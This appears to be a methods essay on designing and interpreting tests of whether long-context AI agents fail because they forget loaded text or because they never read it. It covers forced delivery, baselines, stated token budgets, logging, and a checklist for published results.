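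The folder layout also has to stay the same. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 362 questions about 9,664 workplace documents, divided into eight collections by field. On a sample of 104 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 54.8% with only the relevant collection and 56.7% with all eight in separate folders. Its score fell to 38.5% when all the documents were in one folder, although the questions and the evidence were the same.

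### Free reading and forced delivery

In free reading, the agent gets the folder, its usual tools and a request for the total. In forced delivery, the harness puts every file into the model's context and switches off the tools, so the model can't run a script on the files. If the model does much better under forced delivery, the main problem was probably how the agent read the files. If the agent loaded everything in free reading and the model does equally badly under forced delivery, the errors arise after loading.

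The harness can deliver all the files in one prompt or one file per turn. One file per turn is closer to an agent's normal work, and comparing the two methods shows whether the extra turns hurt performance. They might, since Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier mistakes can lead to new ones.

The tester should run each version of the folder with both free reading and forced delivery. A model can apply the rule 3k + 4 to numbers in its prompt as easily as to numbers it found by searching, so a perfect total from the open version is weak evidence of recall even when all the text was loaded. The tester could also block shortcuts by removing tools, as Shin did, but changing the files first is better because the agent can then work as it normally does.

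Every condition should use the same set of generated folders, so that the tester can compare results folder by folder. More runs give a more precise estimate of the success rate. If an agent succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 30% to 70%. With 50 successes in 100 runs, it is about 40% to 60%.

### Baselines with no text and with only the relevant lines

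In the no-content baseline, the model gets the question and the file names but none of the text. It should almost never give the right total for the blocked version. If it often does, the total is too easy to guess and the test needs new numbers.

This baseline is more informative for questions with a limited choice of answers. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) has 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 online discussions with a median length of about 73,000 tokens. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows the average for 18 models.

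| What the models received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 31.5% |
| Title and opening post, without the replies | 35.4% |
| Question, without the discussion | 38.0% |
| All comments in shuffled order | 40.4% |
| Full discussion | 43.9% |
| Full discussion, with the relevant part identified | 55.0% |

Liu and colleagues correctly conclude that shortcuts are not enough to solve the benchmark, but the average model scored only 18.9 points above guessing with the full discussion and 13 points above guessing with the question but no discussion. About two-thirds of its advantage therefore came from something other than the discussion. This share is approximate because the researchers ran the reduced versions on subsets of the questions.

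In the relevant-lines condition, the model receives only the 100 lines with the numbers, about 2,000 tokens. A model that fails here can't do the addition or doesn't understand the wording, so its failure on the full files would be weak evidence of a recall limit.

The same model has to answer in every condition. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 87.5% when the researchers supplied the evidence, but they also had GPT-4o answer in place of the agent's own model. The 28-point gain therefore combines the effects of better evidence and a different model.

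These conditions form an ordered series. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) uses a similar series, in which models get the instructions alone, the key concepts, the relevant documents, or those documents mixed with distractors. It attributes the difference in results between each pair of neighbouring conditions to one cause. The table below applies this method to two imaginary agents on the blocked version of the 100-file test.

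| Condition | Agent A, correct totals | Agent B, correct totals |
|---|---|---|
| No content | 0% | 0% |
| Relevant lines only | 96% | 96% |
| Forced delivery | 90% | 45% |
| Free reading | 44% | 44% |

Both agents score the same in free reading, but agent A loses 46 points because of what it chooses to read and 6 when filler is added to the relevant lines. Agent B loses 1 point because of what it chooses to read and 51 because of the filler. Agent A therefore needs to read more, while agent B would gain almost nothing from doing so.

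Subtracting scores only approximately separates recall failures from unread content, because the two causes interact. An agent that reads less has a shorter context, which may improve its recall of what it did read. An agent that searches well may even score higher in free reading than under forced delivery.

### Changing the stated token budget

To test whether agents stop because they misjudge their remaining room, the tester can repeat free reading with different stated budgets. The prompt might state a budget of 700,000 tokens in some runs and 1 million in others, and the harness would enforce whichever figure is stated. Reading all the files takes 500,000 tokens, so either budget is enough. If the agent opens more files with the larger budget, it was economising unnecessarily with the smaller one.

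A third set of runs should add an exact count of the remaining tokens to every tool result, to distinguish poor estimates of that number from the learned habit of saving tokens that Devoto and colleagues suspect.

### What the four views predict

| Condition | Models lose track of text | Agents never load the text | Models misjudge their room | Selective reading is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reading, shortcuts open | High coverage, errors in loaded numbers | Low coverage, though the total may be right | Early stop with room left | Low coverage, correct total |
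| Free reading, shortcuts blocked | High coverage, errors in loaded numbers | Low coverage, wrong total | Early stop with room left | Higher coverage, correct total |
| Forced delivery, shortcuts open | Errors, unless the model uses the rule | Correct total | Correct total, unless the model cuts its working short | Correct total at a higher cost |
| Forced delivery, shortcuts blocked | More errors as filler increases | Correct total | Correct total, unless the model cuts its working short | No better than free reading, at a higher cost |
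| Larger stated budget | Little change | Little change | Higher coverage | Little change |
| Relevant lines only | Correct total | Correct total | Correct total | Correct total |
| No content | Wrong total | Wrong total | Wrong total | Wrong total |

The last two rows are the same for every view because they check the test itself, not the views. Forced delivery with shortcuts blocked best separates recall failure from unread content. Free reading with shortcuts blocked is the strongest test of the defence of selective reading, because a competent agent should notice that searching is not enough and open more files.

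Real agents may well match different columns in different runs, or several in one run, so the tester needs a detailed record of each run as well as the averages.

### What to record during a run

For each run, the tester should log the unique lines loaded, the tokens in the context when the agent stopped, and every compaction, including which text remained afterward. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends also keeping the grader's input, rubric and decision, because a wrong score can come from the grader. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior*, some answers counted as wrong only because of formatting or capitalization.

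Lines are a better unit than files for measuring what an agent has read. In one case in *CONTEXTBENCH*, an agent called Prometheus was fixing a bug in a Python library. It retrieved two methods of a class but not the code that sets up new objects. It then passed the class the wrong kind of input, and 26 tests failed. A file-level measure would have counted the file as read.

The benchmark also measures how much relevant code an agent sees but leaves out of its final selection. If G is the set of relevant lines, S the set the agent inspected and F the set it finally selected, then

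recall = |F ∩ G| / |G|

evidence drop = 1 − |F ∩ G| / |S ∩ G|,

where the bars mean the number of lines in a set and ∩ means the lines that two sets share. In the 100-file example, an agent that loads 80 of the numbers and includes 60 of them in its sum has a recall of 60% and an evidence drop of 25%.

The recall figures of 31% to 61% for four models on *CONTEXTBENCH* cover only their final selections. Combining the average recall with the average evidence drop suggests that the models had seen roughly 55% to 74% of the relevant lines. The final selection also includes only what the agent listed as essential, and it may omit code that the agent used.

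To test recall, the tester can copy the finished run, switch off the tools and ask for the number in an early file, such as file 3. The tester can ask about files from the middle and end in separate copies, so that no question affects another. In one more copy, the tester should ask about a file the agent never opened, to see whether it admits this or invents a number. The other questions should cover only text that compaction has not removed.

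Intermediate totals show where an error began. Suppose the agent reads 100 files and reports its running total after every tenth one, and the totals from file 50 onwards are all 10 too high. Scoring the totals would give six errors, but the agent made only one and carried it forward. The tester should also score the change between successive totals. Asking for intermediate totals may help the agent keep track, so in some runs the tester should ask only for the final total.

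After a wrong answer, the tester can supply the relevant lines and ask again. *MemTrace* (2026), a study of memory systems for language models, reported 80% to 85% accuracy when the researchers supplied the evidence and 0% to 33.8% when they relied on the systems. In a further analysis, the systems failed on 69.2% to 88.2% of questions for which a simple search could reach the evidence. These failures don't show that the models forgot the evidence, because text that a search could find may never have entered their context.

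Correct runs need checking too. Guo and colleagues inspected all 413 correct AGORA runs by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no case of an agent reading the answer from a file or skipping the intended reasoning. They had already discarded questions that DeepSeek V4 Pro could answer without the documents. The correct runs took a median of 12 tool calls for GPT-5.5 and 34 for Gemini. The audit is good evidence that the agents did the intended reasoning. It doesn't show that they loaded most of the text, because many of them used scripts to extract and calculate the figures.

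AGORA's categories for failed runs are less useful for separating recall from reading. AGORA does distinguish agents that skipped a required document from agents that opened the right files but took the wrong value. However, its category for exhausted resources combines a full context window with limits on turns, time and compute. GPT-5.5 failed this way on 24.6% of all questions, which is more than half of its failures, but the figure does not show how often the window was full. Another category combines invented answers with forgotten findings.

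### How unread content can look like poor recall

If r is the share of the evidence that an agent loaded, a its accuracy when it loaded the evidence and b its accuracy when it did not, then its overall accuracy is

P(correct) = r·a + (1 − r)·b.

For the planted defects in OverclaimBench, the results of Smyth and colleagues give a = 0.832 and b = 0.018. An agent with these rates that loads the evidence for half of the defects would score

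0.5 × 0.832 + 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.425,

or 42.5%. Someone who saw only this score could take it for poor recall, and an agent that loaded everything but used it correctly 42.5% of the time would indeed score the same. The remedies are very different. If the first agent loaded all the evidence and a stayed the same, its score would rise to 83.2%. If it made perfect use of what it loaded but still loaded only half, its score would rise to just 50.9%.

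Across OverclaimBench, agents reported 1,718 of 3,420 planted defects (50.2%). With the same values of a and b, this implies they loaded all the evidence for about 60% of the defects.

Arya's search systems had the opposite problem. They retrieved all the evidence for 782 of 1,414 questions (r = 0.553). They answered 20.6% of those questions correctly (a = 0.206) and 1.3% of the rest (b = 0.013), for an overall accuracy of about 12%. Retrieving all the evidence for every question would raise accuracy only to 20.6% if a stayed the same, while answering correctly whenever all the evidence was retrieved would raise it to 55.9%.

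The value of r depends on whether the test scores the total or each number. For the 100-file total, one missing number makes the answer wrong, so r is the share of runs in which the agent loaded every number. An agent that opens 99 files in every run has an r of 0 for the total but 0.99 for the individual numbers.

### Why accuracy on loaded text is not pure recall

The figure for *a* depends on more than recall, because to report a defect, an agent has to notice it, understand that it matters, remember it and include it in a one-page brief. In OverclaimBench, a subagent might also have loaded the evidence, or the evidence might have left the context before the agent wrote the brief. The figure for *b* is not a pure guessing rate either, because it includes defects for which the agent loaded part of the evidence.

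LongSocialBench shows how much judgement can matter when all the text is loaded. On 510 of its questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.1% with the full discussion and 66.7% when Liu and colleagues also identified the relevant part. When they instead labelled each comment by the question's criterion, such as whether it supported a proposal, the score rose to 81.4%. With both kinds of help, it reached 98.6%. Labelling the comments already completes much of the task, so a large gain was likely, but the model evidently had more trouble judging comments than finding them.

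The agent's choice of which files to read can also bias a, the accuracy on loaded files. Suppose 50 of the 100 files state their number plainly and 50 need careful interpretation. An agent opens all the easy files and 10 of the hard ones, and gets 95% of the easy numbers and 40% of the hard ones right. Its accuracy on loaded files is 51.5 out of 60, or 85.8%. If it had to read all 100 files with the same accuracy on each type, it would get only 67.5% right. The bias could run the other way if an agent opens a larger share of the hard files than of the easy ones.

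The formula correctly describes past runs, but it predicts the effect of more reading only if *a* stays the same. Under forced delivery, the tester decides what to load, so the agent can't favour easy files, and the measurement includes any loss from the longer context.

### Shortening the text without removing the evidence

Another way to test the effect of length is to remove part of the text and see whether the score changes. This works only if the evidence for the answer remains. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared two ways of cutting the same prompts to 75%, 50% and 25% of their length. One removed the middle regardless of its content, and the other removed only text that the answer did not depend on.

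The table shows exact-match scores on BABILong, which hides simple facts in passages from books. Arjmandi ran the full prompts twice, once for each method, and the two scores differed by at most 1.2 points. The table gives the score from the first run.

| Model | Full prompt | A quarter left, middle removed | A quarter left, evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
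| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the middle left all the facts intact in only 0.8% of prompts, so the models mostly answered without the necessary evidence. A researcher who looked only at those scores might conclude that shortening prompts hurts performance. When Arjmandi kept the evidence, the two weaker models improved significantly and the two stronger ones hardly changed.

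The results were similar on GraphWalks, where removing the middle lowered each model's score by 35 to 43 points and removing only irrelevant connections caused no significant change. On MRCR, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still lost 11.2 points even when the needles were kept. Arjmandi suggests that the model used other parts of the conversation, so even careful selection can remove useful content.

This comparison is well controlled, but its prompts were fairly short, with a median of about 7,000 tokens for BABILong and 68,000 for GraphWalks. The results are therefore weak evidence about a 500,000-token folder. A quarter of the BABILong prompts also came from a version with no filler to remove. The average gains may therefore understate the benefit for longer prompts.

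Arjmandi used Oolong as a negative control, a case in which the method should not help, because every entry counts toward the answer and there is no irrelevant text to remove. He removed some entries anyway and recalculated the correct answer from the rest. Across three Claude models and both methods, scores changed by −5.5 to +2.7 points, and none of the changes was significant. Arjmandi nevertheless concludes that removing entries damages accuracy, which these results do not show.

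The control has two weaknesses. With nothing removed, the recalculated answer should always match the original, but it matched for only 94% of the prompts. The questions also asked for the most or least common label, and a quarter of the entries gave the same answer as the full set in 73% of cases, so an agent could skip most of the text and still often be right. A total is a stricter test because leaving out any number changes it. In the 100-file example, the tester could delete 50 files and ask for the total of the rest, which halves both the text and the work.

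### Costs and side effects of the controls

Forced delivery can give a model far more irrelevant text than it would have chosen to load. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which tests conversational agents that rely on a collection of documents, the best models completed only about 12% of tasks when the whole collection was in their prompt. The researchers attribute this to the extra documents and conclude that searching still helps. A low score under forced delivery may overstate how often an agent fails to recall what it has read in normal work. To check, the tester can record what an agent loaded in free reading and deliver the same text to a fresh copy of the model.

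Delivering a text also doesn't ensure that the model uses it. The tester can ask for a short note on each file, but the notes may help the model remember, which changes the task again. Delivering the 100 files one per turn is also expensive, because the harness resends the earlier files with each call, so a single run processes about 25 million input tokens.

Blocking tools makes a test less realistic, and banning scripts would penalise a sound method. In one correct AGORA run, GPT-5.5 wrote a program to read a complicated table and calculate a growth rate of 51%. Some models that only matched text used the wrong part of the table or answered 151%.

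The harness can also make an agent look as if it had skipped files. Suppose the agent prints ten of the 100 files with one command, and the output is 50,000 tokens long. A harness such as Claude Code may return only a short preview. The log of tool calls would list ten opened files, but most of their text would be missing from the log of tool results because it was never loaded. The tester needs both logs to see whether the agent tried to read the files, whether the tool result included a notice that text was missing, and whether the agent asked for the rest.

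Changing the harness can change scores substantially even when the files stay the same. On the sample of 104 AGORA questions, GPT-5.5 scored 54.8% in a minimal harness, 60.6% in the OpenClaw harness and 68.3% in the OpenHands harness. But the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 11.5% in the minimal harness and 2.9% in OpenHands.

### A checklist for published results

A study that blames a long reading failure on recall or on unread content should report:

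- the share of unique lines loaded, taken from tool results, with the main agent and its subagents counted separately
- the tokens in the context when the agent stopped, the size of the window and any other limit on the run
- every compaction or cut in the tool output, and whether the evidence was still in the context for the final answer
- the same model's scores with no content, with only the relevant lines and under forced delivery
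- the harness version, the available tools and the exact prompt, including any stated token budget
- accuracy on early items and intermediate totals as well as the final answer
- the number of runs, the confidence intervals and the scoring rule
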